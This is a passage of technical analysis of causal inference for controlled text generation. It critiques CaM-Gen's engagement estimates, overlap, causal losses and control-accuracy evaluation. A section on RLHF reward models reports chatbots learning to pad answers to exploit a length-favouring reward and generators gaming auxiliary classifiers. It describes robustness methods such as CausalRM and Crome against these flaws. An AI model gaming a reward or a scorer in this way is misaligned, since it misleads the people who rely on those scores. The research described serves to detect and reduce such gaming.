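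Their solution uses two guesses about the hidden condition, W and Z. Given the condition and the recorded covariates, W and Z must be unrelated to each other, W must be unrelated to the treatment, and Z must be unrelated to the outcome once the treatment is also known. Both must carry information about the condition. The analysis can then correct for errors in the guesses even if no one knows which patients had the condition. To meet these requirements, Chen and colleagues take the guesses from separate documents written before the treatment, such as nursing notes and heart-scan reports. If both came from one document, an odd phrase in it could mislead both models in the same way.

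The first three requirements can't be tested directly without knowing the hidden condition. Chen and colleagues instead check the association between the two guesses and stop the analysis if it looks wrong. In their tests on synthetic data and on real clinical notes with partly simulated data, this check caught the failures, and the estimates that passed had little bias.

Applying this to news would require two texts about a story's importance that existed before the article, perhaps a press release and an editor's planning note. The article itself can't be used because it contains the treatment. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) describes a newer method that may be less demanding. It learns a compact summary of all covariates and proxies that makes the treatment groups comparable, so the analyst need not decide which role each proxy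 plays. The method still needs proxies that reflect the hidden factor.

### Overlap

Weighting also requires every kind of article to occur both with and without the treatment. If the propensity π(x) is 0.99 for some kind, on average one article in a hundred of that kind lacks the treatment, and that article gets a weight of 100. One viral article can then determine the estimate. If π(x) is exactly 1, there are no untreated articles of that kind to compare with the treated ones.

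Text features are prone to this problem because they constrain one another. If a 500-word article has 80 verbs, 40 adjectives, 20 adverbs and 30 pronouns, the other 330 words are nouns and small words such as "the" and "of". English grammar keeps the proportion of small words fairly stable, so once the other counts are fixed, the noun count can't vary much.

Goyal and colleagues report that their propensity models were right for 93% to 96% of articles, with 95% for nouns, and present this as a strength. It would be a strength in a classifier, but in causal estimation it is a warning sign of poor overlap, because a model that can nearly always tell from x whether an article has many nouns will produce many scores close to 0 or 1. The accuracy figures alone don't prove that overlap failed. If only 5% of articles counted as having many nouns, a model that always answered "few" would also be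 right 95% of the time. A plot of the propensity scores would show whether overlap failed, but the paper doesn't include one.

Richer descriptions of a text make overlap worse. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, show the trade-off in a formula for the bias that remains when x leaves out part of the text:

bias² ≤ σ² · ν² · C_Y² · C_D²

σ² is the outcome model's average squared error, and ν² is the average squared weight. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D, which express how much the omitted information could explain about the outcome and the treatment. A more detailed x usually lowers σ² but raises ν².

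In the invented archive, ν² is 6.25. If 99% of political articles and 1% of local ones had short sentences, ν² would be 101 and, with the other quantities unchanged, the possible bias would be four times as large. In the original archive, where σ² is 0.193, omitted information could account for the whole estimated effect of 0.10 once C_Y · C_D reached 0.09.

Lin and colleagues tested their approach on Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial supplied the true difference. Most ways of representing the posts gave an estimate with the right sign. Reducing two large text embeddings to 200 dimensions improved overlap and moved both estimates into the trial's confidence interval. But all of their own confidence intervals included both zero and the trial's result, so this was a weak check.

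A failure of overlap can produce absurd results even when readers are assigned texts at random. To estimate the effect of mentioning military service, Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,886 voters rated randomly assigned biographies of politicians on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 7% of the 5,291 ratings they used were for biographies that mentioned military service.

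| Method | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura's | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| BERT, outcome model only | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| BERT, doubly robust | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

The two older methods compress each biography into a vector that has to predict both the rating and the treatment. The vector therefore encodes who served in the military, and all 5,291 propensity scores fell below 0.01 or above 0.99. Imai and Nakamura had the language model Llama 3 repeat each biography and took the model's internal vector for it. They then compressed that vector using only the ratings and estimated propensity scores from the result. Nobody knows the true effect, but 4.9 points is at least believable. The narrow interval around −4.3 also shows that a small standard error doesn't make an estimate reliable when the method's assumptions fail.

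### Changing one feature alone

An ATE for noun count assumes that someone could change the number of nouns and nothing else. An example from Goyal and colleagues shows how hard that is. They split a sentence about a girl trying to keep up with a dog into two, but in doing so they also cut the word count from 16 to 12 and the noun count from three to two, and added that the girl panted.

Holding the other features fixed also changes what an estimate measures. CaM-Gen's word-count effect on participation, −0.382, describes an article that loses words but keeps the same number of sentences, nouns and verbs, which is an unusual way to edit. Deleting sentences lowers both the word count and the sentence count, and CaM-Gen estimates that fewer words increase participation while fewer sentences reduce it. The word-count effect alone therefore does not show whether a shorter article would draw more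 comments.

*Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes the natural effect of a text feature from its isolated effect, using optimism as an example. Optimistic texts also tend to express positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimism includes part of the effect of that emotion, while the isolated effect leaves it out. The natural effect suits someone who wants to know how optimistic texts do as they normally occur. CaM-Gen needs isolated effects, because a generator rewarded for a particular count may change that count without changing the qualities that usually accompany it.

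The necessary condition, which Imai and Nakamura call separability, is that a writer can change the treatment without changing any other feature that affects readers. Military service in a biography roughly meets this condition, since a writer can add or remove it. When Imai and Nakamura simulated a treatment and a confounder defined by nearly the same words, every method they tried did badly, including their own.

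*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the property a writer intends from the one a reader perceives, because the reader produces the outcome. If noun-heavy articles do badly because readers find them bureaucratic, a generator that removes nouns but still sounds bureaucratic will not improve the outcome.

Language models can create the missing comparison. The method in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) has a model rewrite each observed text with the desired change, then estimates the outcome of the new version. According to the paper, the model may also change other features of the text.

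In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) try to correct for such side effects. They generated 607,500 texts with three language models, boosting one internal feature at a time by varying amounts. Controlling for a full embedding of each text removes overlap, because the treatment can be predicted almost perfectly from the embedding. They therefore predicted each number in the embedding from the treatment, subtracted the prediction, and controlled for what was left. This substantially reduced the bias in simulations with a true effect of 5, but the test favored the method because the simulated outcomes depended on the same adjusted embeddings.

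The subtraction would be risky on an archive like CaM-Gen's, because it can remove the confounder along with the treatment. Suppose the invented archive codes politics as 1 and local news as 0, so that the topic variable averages 0.8 for articles with short sentences and 0.2 for the others. After these averages are subtracted, the topic variable no longer correlates with sentence length, so a linear regression that controls for the adjusted variable gives the naive 0.34 again. Feldman and colleagues faced less of this problem because they compared texts generated from the same starting texts.

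### Evidence from randomized headlines

Upworthy's headline tests remove many of these confounders. Gligorić and colleagues analyzed 24,333 pairs of headlines from these tests. When other features were equal, the longer headline in a pair had about a 52% chance of winning, and a headline with a negative word had about a 54% chance against one without. Readability had no clear effect. All eleven features together predicted the winner 54.4% of the time.

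*Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) compared Upworthy's headline tests with 7,371 from the *Washington Post*. Longer headlines got more clicks at Upworthy, but length made no difference at the *Post*. Simpler wording got more clicks on both sites, but differences in simplicity explained only about 0.3% of the variation in click differences at the *Post* and 0.05% at Upworthy.

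Even these tests randomize whole headlines, not individual features. The two Batman headlines differ in length, but also in tone, whether they name the hero and whether they ask a question. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) describes its estimates from 22,743 Upworthy trials as the causal effect of negative and emotional words. But an editor who adds a negative word usually changes something else too, so the separability problem remains.

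The Upworthy archive also has a randomization fault. *TEA-Time* (2026) reports that between June 2013 and January 2014, a misconfigured cache served one version at a time instead of choosing at random for each visitor, so a headline could win because it ran at a better hour. The archive's maintainers estimate that the fault affected about 22% of all tests. Shulman and colleagues' Upworthy data span that period, as does the archive that Gligorić and colleagues used.

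None of these experiments varied article length or counted comments, so they can't confirm or refute CaM-Gen's estimates. But they do make its largest effects look doubtful. The experiments controlled for confounders far better than CaM-Gen did, and in them simple features of wording changed clicks only slightly, while the effect of length depended on the site.

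## Adding causal features to the training loss

After applying their cut-offs, Goyal and colleagues had a short list of features for each metric, such as the numbers of words, sentences and nouns. To get the generator to use these features, they added a causal loss based on another auxiliary classifier, which receives the feature values of a generated article but none of its words.

### The causal loss

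In training, the generator writes an article x̃ for a target y. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, extracts the causal features t(x̃) from the article, and a separate fastText model F′ predicts the engagement class from those features alone. The loss is

L_causal = E[ −log P_F′(y | t(x̃)) ]

Like the metric loss, the causal loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target, but only a change in the feature values can raise that confidence. The full training loss is L_G + L_metric + L_causal, with all three weights set to 1.

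The paper doesn't explain why it uses a support vector machine to count words, an odd choice when a short program can count them exactly. It also doesn't explain how it gives numeric features to F′, since fastText takes words as input. If 412 and 413 became separate tokens, F′ would learn nothing about one from examples of the other.

The paper also doesn't explain how a gradient passes from the feature counts back to the generator. Counting blocks the gradient, as sampling does, because the number of nouns can change only in whole steps. The paper names REINFORCE only for the metric loss, but it would work here too, with P_F′ as the reward. Another option is to use the expected count, which changes smoothly with the generator's probabilities. If the generator gives nouns a combined probability of 0.3 at each of 100 positions, the expected number of nouns is 30.

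A more basic problem is that the causal estimates only decide which features go into t. Their signs and sizes play no further part, because F′ learns from ordinary past articles and so picks up ordinary correlations. In the invented archive of political and local news, 62% of articles with short sentences drew many comments, compared with 28% of those with long ones. Correcting for topic changed these figures to 50% and 40%. An F′ trained on that archive would learn the uncorrected figures:

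| | Loss for short sentences | Loss for long sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F′ trained on the archive | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| F′ with topic corrected | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

The generator would therefore get more than three times the proper incentive to write short sentences. If confounding were strong enough to reverse a correlation, the loss would push the feature in the wrong direction, even though the feature had passed a causal test. Training F′ on articles weighted by their propensity scores would reduce the problem, but the paper doesn't mention this step.

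### The causal CVAE

The CVAE has no separate causal loss. Goyal and colleagues instead add t to the lower bound that the model maximizes:

log p(x,t|c) ≥ E[log p(x|c,z,y)] + E[log p(t|x,c,z,y)] − E[KL(q(z|t,x,c,y) ‖ p(z|c,y))] − KL(q(y|t,x,c) ‖ p(y|c))

Here x is the next sentence, c the preceding sentences, z the hidden vector, t the causal features and y the target. Both recognition networks now receive t as well as the sentence. The new term, E[log p(t|x,c,z,y)], rewards the model for recovering t from the other four variables. This is meant to make z encode the features, so that a z drawn for "high" leads to a sentence with the features of popular articles.

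The new term does little to make z carry a plan for the causal features t. These features are counts of what is in x, and the network that predicts t takes x as input. If that network counted perfectly, the term would reach its maximum of zero whatever z contained. The recognition networks could also, in principle, compute t from x, but giving them t as an extra input can still help because small recurrent networks count badly. A term of the form log p(t|c,z,y), without x, would have forced z and y to carry the plan.

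### What the features added

The following table gives control accuracies in percent, before and after the causal features were added.

| Outcome metric | GPT-2, metric loss | GPT-2, causal | Gain | CVAE, metric-guided | CVAE, causal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation (Webhose) | 62.78 | 69.86 | 7.08 | 54.43 | 55.66 | 1.23 |
| Replies (Webhose) | 60.17 | 68.27 | 8.10 | 56.14 | 60.00 | 3.86 |
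| Comments (New York Times) | 53.82 | 54.36 | 0.54 | 44.42 | 54.59 | 10.17 |
| Upvotes (New York Times) | 53.66 | 59.54 | 5.88 | 43.21 | 53.96 | 10.75 |

Most of these gains are too large to be chance, given standard errors of roughly 1.1 points on Webhose and 2.3 on the *Times* data. The exceptions are GPT-2 on comments and the CVAE on participation. On replies, the causal loss added 8 points, while the metric loss had added almost nothing.

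The pattern of gains is hard to explain, though. GPT-2 gained most on Webhose, while the CVAE gained most on the *Times*, where the estimated effects were far smaller. The causal CVAE even finished slightly ahead of the causal GPT-2 on comments. If the gains came from real effects of the features on readers, both generators should benefit on the same metrics.

The experiment also lacks a comparison that would isolate the role of causality. Goyal and colleagues didn't train a version with all the counts, or one with only the counts that had failed the cut-off. Any extra classifier based on new features of the text might have raised the scores, whether or not those features cause anything.

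To check whether the generator had changed the features, they had the causal GPT-2 and the marker-only baseline write articles for low, medium and high participation, then compared the articles' average features. The estimated effect of word count on participation was negative, and the causal model's "high" articles were shorter on average than its "low" ones. Its other causal features also changed in the direction of their estimated effects. The baseline's features barely changed with the target, or changed inconsistently.

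So the features changed in the way the loss rewards. Nobody read the articles, so the check can't show that readers would respond. It also has two smaller weaknesses. The baseline lacked the metric loss and the target insertions, so these may account for part of the shift. The check measured nouns and verbs as shares of all words, while the effects were estimated for their counts.

### Taking the confounder out of the generator

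CaM-Gen uses causal methods to study how text features affect engagement. Causal methods can also address a generator's tendency to produce not only the requested attribute but also others that happened to accompany it in the training data.

In *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, Hu and Li (2022) selected Yelp reviews so that 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of other reviews, such as those of shops, were negative. A model that learns p(x | y = positive) from these reviews will mostly write about restaurants when someone asks for a positive review.

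They replaced p(x | y) with p(x | do(y)), the distribution of text that would result if someone set the sentiment without regard to anything else. If z stands for the confounder, the two can be written as

p(x | y) = Σ p(x | y, z) · p(z | y)

p(x | do(y)) = Σ p(x | y, z) · p(z)

where both sums run over the values of z. The second line is the backdoor formula. The only difference is the weight on each value of z. Suppose half of all reviews are about restaurants. Among positive reviews, restaurants make up 90%, so the first formula produces nine restaurant reviews in ten. The second uses the overall share and produces five in ten.

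A confounder such as a customer's taste or a restaurant's popularity is unlikely to be recorded. Hu and Li therefore treat z as a hidden vector and infer it with a variational autoencoder built from 117-million-parameter GPT-2 models. To tie z to the confounder, they train z to predict a proxy, the review's category. Only 10,000 of the 510,000 training reviews had a category label, and about 1,000 of those went against the pattern. To generate a text, the program samples z from a small network that approximates the distribution of z over all the training reviews, then decodes it with the requested sentiment.

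When trained on the usual lower bound alone, the decoder can learn to ignore y, as in other CVAEs. Hu and Li therefore add three objectives, all based on a counterfactual text x′. To produce x′, the model infers z from a real review, switches the sentiment, and writes a new version.

- A sentiment classifier should assign x′ to the new sentiment. The gradient reaches the generator through Gumbel-softmax.
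- The z inferred from x′ should match the original z, since only the sentiment was meant to change.
- Where the category is known, the z inferred from x′ should still predict it.

The last two, the balancing objectives, penalize the model for turning a bad review of a shop into a good review of a restaurant.

For the other test, Hu and Li used online biographies, with gender as the attribute and occupation as the confounder. They divided the occupations into two groups, one including nurses and dietitians and the other rappers and surgeons, and gender matched occupation group in 95% of the biographies. Bias in the table is the percentage of generated texts whose category or occupation group is the one usually paired with the requested attribute in the training data, so 50 means no bias.

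| Model | Yelp accuracy | Yelp bias | Yelp perplexity | Biography accuracy | Biography bias | Biography perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional language model | 79.1 | 78.7 | 50.4 | 95.5 | 84.7 | 17.0 |
| Same, with predicted confounder labels | 80.3 | 78.9 | 50.8 | 93.3 | 72.3 | 18.5 |
| GeDi | 80.9 | 74.3 | 83.2 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 27.8 |
| Classifier objective, no balancing | 91.1 | 89.2 | 54.1 | 97.3 | 70.1 | 29.4 |
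| Full model | 96.3 | 59.8 | 51.3 | 99.2 | 62.4 | 32.0 |

On Yelp, the classifier objective without balancing raised accuracy by 12 points, but it also raised bias from 78.7 to 89.2 because the classifier had learned from the same skewed reviews. Suppose a review's wording is four times as likely in a positive review as in a negative one. In the training data, the odds that a restaurant review is positive are 9 to 1, so an ideal classifier gives this one a 0.97 probability of being positive (odds of 36 to 1). For a shop review with the same wording, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the probability is only 0.31. A generator trained to get a high score for "positive" can therefore raise its score by writing about food.

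The same could happen with CaM-Gen, whose two auxiliary classifiers also learned from uncorrected archives. It doesn't always happen, though. On the biographies, the classifier objective alone lowered the bias, probably because words such as "she" and "he" make gender easy to classify, so the classifier needs occupation less as a clue.

The full model gave the best accuracy and the lowest bias on both datasets. Human ratings of 100 sentences per model showed the same pattern, with bias falling from 73 to 56 on Yelp and from 82 to 60 on the biographies, compared with the model that used predicted labels. Fluency worsened mainly on the biographies, where perplexity rose from 17.0 to 32.0, though most of that rise was present before balancing was added. Raters saw a smaller decline in fluency, from 4.43 to 4.25 on a five-point scale.

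These texts were at most 20 tokens long, with one attribute and one confounder that the researchers knew in advance. The method also assumes that the attribute is a cause of the text, which is reasonable for sentiment because a customer's opinion shapes the review. But comments arrive after an article is finished, so setting their number in a causal model would leave the article unchanged, and p(x | do(y)) would equal p(x).

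Separating topic from target is the useful part for an outcome metric. CaM-Gen partly does this by including a topic and keywords in the prompt along with the engagement class. If the prompt specifies baking, the generator can't meet every request for high engagement by writing about politics. But putting the topic in the prompt creates a different problem.

### When the prompt predicts the attribute

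If most articles about politics were popular, a generator can learn to infer the engagement class from the topic and rely less on the marker. Chai, Pryzant and colleagues at Microsoft measured this effect in *FAST* (2022). They trained BART, a pretrained transformer, to write headlines for news articles, with a control code for "short" (up to about 55 characters) or "long".

The code is meant to determine the headline's length, but the length can also be predicted from the article. A classifier given only the article correctly predicted the length of the original headline 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always predicting "long". Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and articles on niche subjects, such as a pet-adoption site, tended to have shorter ones. BART produced a headline of the requested length 89.6% of the time when that length matched the original headline's, but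 only 64.1% of the time when it didn't.

Most of this failure would not show up on an ordinary test set, because each article is paired with the length of its real headline. It would appear when a user asks for a short headline for an article of the "long" type.

Chai and colleagues tried two remedies. One resamples the training data with inverse-propensity weights, so that articles whose headlines have an unusual length for their content appear more often. The other, called FAST, creates the missing examples:

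1. Train a generator with control codes in the usual way.
2. Have it write a version of each output for every code that the original example lacked.
3. Use a classifier or a rule to discard versions that don't match their code.
4. Train again on the original and new examples together.

They also tested both methods on sentences for reviews of scientific papers, with nine possible purposes, and on search ads, with nine advertising strategies. The figures are control accuracies in percent.

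| Method | Headlines | Paper reviews | Search ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control code only | 78.0 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Propensity resampling | 79.0 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| FAST | 82.5 | 87.1 | 80.5 |

Resampling helped little, partly because it repeats rare examples many times. When the researchers drew 10,000 headlines without repeats, the gain from resampling rose from 1 point to 2.3. FAST depended on the filter in step 3, which removed 25% to 40% of the new examples. Without the filter, accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points, which on headlines made the model less accurate than the one that used only control codes.

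FAST's gain on search ads is partly an artifact, because the classifier that scored the results had also filtered the training examples. Five professional raters put the accuracy at 58.4% for FAST and 52.1% for the control code alone, a gain of 6 points rather than the 12 measured by the classifier. Headline length doesn't have this problem because a program can measure it exactly.

FAST assumes that every code makes sense for every context, an assumption that Chai and colleagues acknowledge can fail. If a paper's authors never wrote a rebuttal, for example, the generator has to invent a sentence about it. Engagement classes would be harder still, because the filter would need a classifier that predicts how readers would respond to the generated text. A generator could write a "low" version of an article about school closures, but a classifier trained on past articles would probably label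 it "high" because of the subject.

### Scoring each word by its effect

A biased classifier can still be useful if one asks it a different question. In place of asking how toxic a sentence is, Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, ask how much the toxicity score changes when a single word is replaced. They mask the word, let a language model fill the gap with likely alternatives, and calculate

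effect of word w = average of [ score with w − average score with the alternatives ]

where the outer average runs over all sentences in the data that contain w. Their example is a sentence that calls people of one gender stupid, with a toxicity score of 0.92. With words such as "smart" in place of "stupid", the average falls to 0.05, so "stupid" has an effect of 0.87 in that sentence. Replacing the word for the gender leaves the average at 0.88, an effect of 0.04. A method that looked only at which words occur in toxic sentences could blame both.

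Madhavan and colleagues stored the effects in a table, with separate scores for offense, abuse and hate. The calculation took 0.75 GPU hours and needs to run only once. The loss for a generated sentence is either the highest effect among its words or the sum of all their effects. The sum can penalize a harmless passage for its length, because ten words with effects of 0.04 each have a maximum of 0.04 but a sum of 0.40. To keep the model fluent, the researchers alternated this loss with ordinary language modeling on non-toxic text.

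The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT, another open model, and generated 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts. For harmless prompts, the chance that OPT produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 23.7% to 12.0%. For toxic prompts, it stayed at 96.6%. The table gives each word one score regardless of context, which limits what a model can learn from it. For example, "stupid" gets the same score in "You are stupid" and "nobody here is stupid".

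Madhavan and Wadhawan (2024), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, prove that a harmless word's estimated average effect on toxicity is at most 0.25. The proof, which the paper's 2023 version gives in full, assumes a simple classifier that scores each word by the share p of its sentences that are toxic, and each sentence by its highest-scoring word. Suppose 60% of the sentences that mention some group are toxic, always because of another, higher-scoring word. Replacing the group's name in those sentences doesn't change the score. In the other 40%, replacing it can lower the score by at most 0.6, so the average effect is at most 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24. In general the limit is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25.

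The proof also requires the replacement word to be less toxic than the rest of the sentence. Real classifiers are more complicated, so the researchers tested seven of them on two collections of online comments. With logistic regression on one collection, the word "gay" had a predicted toxicity of 0.470 and an effect of 0.167. The effects they list for four group terms are all below 0.25. But for some small neural networks the effect was higher than the prediction. In one case, "African" had a predicted toxicity of 0.000 and an effect of 0.200. The experiments tested only classifiers, so they don't show how a generator trained on the scores would behave.

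Both papers call these scores average treatment effects, the term CaM-Gen uses, but the outcome here is a classifier's output. Replacing a word and scoring the sentence again takes a fraction of a second, so the researchers could repeat the experiment as often as they liked. The scores therefore reliably show what changes the classifier's output, but if the classifier misjudges a word in every context, that word's effect score will be wrong too.

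### Reward models that ignore irrelevant features

Developers now use similar ideas in the reward models that score answers when chatbots are trained on human preferences. People may prefer longer answers in the training data because those answers contain more information. A reward model can then learn to favor length itself, and the chatbot learns to pad its answers. Some earlier remedies target length directly, but they require developers to know in advance which feature will cause the problem.

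In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that requirement. Their model, CausalRM, splits the internal vector for an answer into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward from the causal part only. An adversary tries to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and the encoder learns to make it fail. A decoder has to rebuild the original vector from both parts, so neither can be empty. CausalRM uses the same components as the autoencoders with adversaries, but applies them to the scorer instead of the generator.

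Yang and colleagues tested reward models with a misleading cue. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, then added the phrase at random to the test answers. The accuracy of a standard reward model fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%. On two sets of math problems, chatbots trained with CausalRM averaged 74.0% correct, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative.

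It is not clear why CausalRM resisted the false clue. Its loss keeps whatever predicts preferences in the causal part, and the planted phrase did predict them. A judge that chose the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would have been right on 80% of the altered training pairs. Nothing in the loss marks the phrase as irrelevant. The limit on how much information the causal part can hold may have helped, but the training data can't fully justify calling that part "causal".

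Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add the missing information by changing answers on purpose. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the result a tie, since neither answer is any use there. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

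−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where σ is the sigmoid. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 at a difference of 2. A reward model that favored the longer answer regardless of the question would pay this penalty.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Crome correctly ranked 87.8% of the answer pairs in a standard benchmark, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Crome was also more accurate than both on 21 of 23 tests that altered the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. However, on difficult chat questions, it did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons. Some of the gain comes from the quality of the rewriting model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a smaller open model did the rewriting, Crome scored 85.2%.

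Of these methods, Crome's rewrites come closest to changing one feature while holding the rest fixed. They work because a language model has already learned that correct answers are better than incorrect ones, so it can label its own rewrites. It has no comparable basis for predicting which version of an article will draw more comments, so a publisher who wanted to train an engagement model this way would have to show both versions to readers.

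## Measuring control accuracy

Control accuracy is the share of generated texts that an evaluation classifier assigns to the requested target. If a generator writes n texts, yᵢ is the target for text xᵢ, and C(x) is the class that the evaluation classifier gives to text x, then

control accuracy = (number of texts for which C(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

The score also depends on the classifier, the mix of targets, the prompts and the number of texts, so a paper needs to report all four.

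Changing only the prompts can turn a high control score into a low one. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered GPT-2 toward positive sentiment using two other models, one fine-tuned on positive movie reviews and the other on negative ones. The steered continuations were positive 94.5% of the time for neutral prompts, which plain GPT-2 continued positively about half the time, but only 36.4% of the time for prompts that plain GPT-2 had always continued negatively.

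Researchers also have to decide what counts as successful control. When Lorandi and Belz used BOLT to generate texts with four given keywords, 99.0% of the texts had at least one of them, but only 26.7% had all four.

Feng and colleagues' paper on KEST is a good example of full reporting. They generated 10 movie reviews per sentiment for each of 100 prompts, and 300 news texts per topic. They trained their evaluation classifiers on the full labeled datasets but gave the generator only 3% to 5% of the labels. They also ran the classifiers on real test texts, which gives a rough upper limit for the scores. Real movie reviews scored 96.2 on F1, which balances missed and false detections, and KEST's reviews scored 91.8.

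Goyal and colleagues report that CaM-Gen's evaluation classifiers correctly classified 79.8% to 81.4% of real test articles. They don't state how many articles they generated or the mix of targets, but they compared generated articles with test articles that had the same keywords and target. This suggests that they generated one text per test article, with targets in the same proportions as in the data.

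### Three checks on CaM-Gen's scores

The calculations below, which are not in the CaM-Gen paper, use only its published numbers and the assumption of one text per test article.

On Webhose, a generator whose text the classifier always labeled "low" would score about 52%, the share of that class in the data. The marker-only GPT-2 and the baseline CVAE scored between 50.6% and 51.9%, so there is no evidence that either responded to the target. On the *New York Times* data, where the classes are almost equal, the same strategy would score about 34%. The baselines scored 37% to 39%, only slightly better than a generator with no control.

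Requesting each class equally often or reporting accuracy by class would remove this problem. Goyal and colleagues plotted the results by class for participation. "Medium" was the hardest target. The versions with the metric and causal losses improved on both "low" and "high", so their gains can't come just from writing more "low" articles.

The evaluation classifier's own errors also distort the score. Suppose it is right for 80% of articles and its errors fall evenly on the two wrong classes. It then accepts 80% of the articles that are on target and 10% of those that are not:

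observed score = 0.8 · true share + 0.1 · (1 − true share)

true share = (observed score − 0.1) / 0.7

Under this assumption, even a perfect generator would score only 80%. The correction raises all the GPT-2 scores for participation and widens the gaps between them (figures in percent):

| GPT-2 version | Observed score | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 51.93 | 60 |
| Insertions, trained with L_G | 59.94 | 71 |
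| Metric loss added | 62.78 | 75 |
| Causal loss added | 69.86 | 86 |

The corrected score of 60% doesn't establish whether the marker-only baseline used the target. It is higher than the 52% that would be on target if the baseline always wrote "low" articles, but classifiers trained on uneven data tend to favor the largest class, which can inflate the corrected score. Suppose the classifier recognizes 95% of "low" articles and 64% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 80%, and mislabels the remaining "low" articles evenly among the other classes. A generator that always wrote "low" articles would then score 51% before correction and 58% after, both close to the baseline's scores.

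The correction also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on generated text as on real text, which can be far from true. Hu and Li's evaluation classifier for sentiment was 87% accurate on real Yelp reviews, but it labeled 96.3% of their model's output as having the requested sentiment. The two-class version of the formula then gives an impossible true share of 113%. Human raters found the requested sentiment in 97% of the output, so the uncorrected score was about right. The generated reviews were probably more clearly positive or negative than real ones, which made them easier to classify. If CaM-Gen's articles are also easier to classify than real ones, 86% is too high an estimate.

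The last check concerns sampling. For a score p based on n texts, the 95% margin of error is about

2 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

A tenth of the *Times* articles is about 940, which gives a margin of error of 3.2 points at a score of 54%. Adding the causal loss raised GPT-2's accuracy on comments by only 0.54 points. Detecting a true difference that small would take about 68,000 texts from each system. A generator can produce that many, but texts that share a prompt tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information than a text for a new prompt. The margin also doesn't include variation between training runs, which the CaM-Gen paper doesn't report.

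For the same reason, the causal CVAE's 0.23-point lead over the causal GPT-2 on comments is effectively a tie. According to the caption of CaM-Gen's results table, the causal transformer beats all other methods on control. That is wrong for comments even if we ignore the margin of error, because the causal CVAE scored higher.

### Why the evaluation classifier must be separate

Goyal and colleagues describe computing the metric loss with a fastText classifier trained on past articles and evaluating control with fastText classifiers trained on "available data". They report no separate model for evaluation. If they used the same classifier for both, control accuracy on the test prompts mainly measures how well training lowered the metric loss.

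Suppose the auxiliary classifier has learned that the word "governor" predicts high participation, because articles about governors were often political. The generator can raise its score by mentioning governors in an article about baking. An evaluation classifier with the same error would count the article as meeting the target. Retraining fastText from a different random initialization would hardly help, because the new classifier would learn from the same articles and would also ignore word order.

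This kind of training also undermines the error correction. The formula assumes that the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of off-target articles, but training a generator on the classifier's score rewards such errors and can raise that rate. If the rate rose to 40%, the causal GPT-2's score of 69.86% would correspond to a true on-target share of 75% instead of 86%.

Hu and Li used separate classifiers for training and evaluation, and trained them on different data. The classifier used to train their generator learned from the skewed Yelp reviews and was 83% accurate on balanced test data. The evaluation classifier learned from a large unbiased set, so it was less likely to treat mentions of food as a sign of praise. Its scores were close to the human ratings. For the comparison model, raters found the requested sentiment in 80.0% of sentences, compared with 80.3% for the classifier. On the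 biographies, the raters and the classifier differed by less than 3 points for both models.

Separate models can still share a source of error. In the DExperts study, the evaluation classifier was trained on the same collection of movie reviews as the two steering models, so all three may have learned the same spurious cues. Human judgments do support the study's main result. When systems had to continue positive prompts negatively, raters preferred DExperts to four other systems, including plain GPT-2, in 62% to 78% of comparisons.

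### Human raters after optimization

Optimizing for a classifier's score can make it diverge from human judgment. The clearest evidence comes from detoxification, where the target is text without insults or threats. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared human ratings with scores from Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity classifier. Raters found the detoxified text less toxic, and their average ratings mostly rose and fell with the classifier's scores. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. The paper concludes that lowering the scores further might not make the text less toxic.

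A toxicity classifier's flags become less reliable as a model produces less toxic text, even if the model doesn't game the classifier. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, 17% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, false alarms rise to 82% of the flagged texts, although the classifier hasn't changed. Further training to lower the score then mostly removes harmless text. *DExperts* cites earlier work showing that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities and in text by members of racial minorities, so this text is especially likely to disappear.

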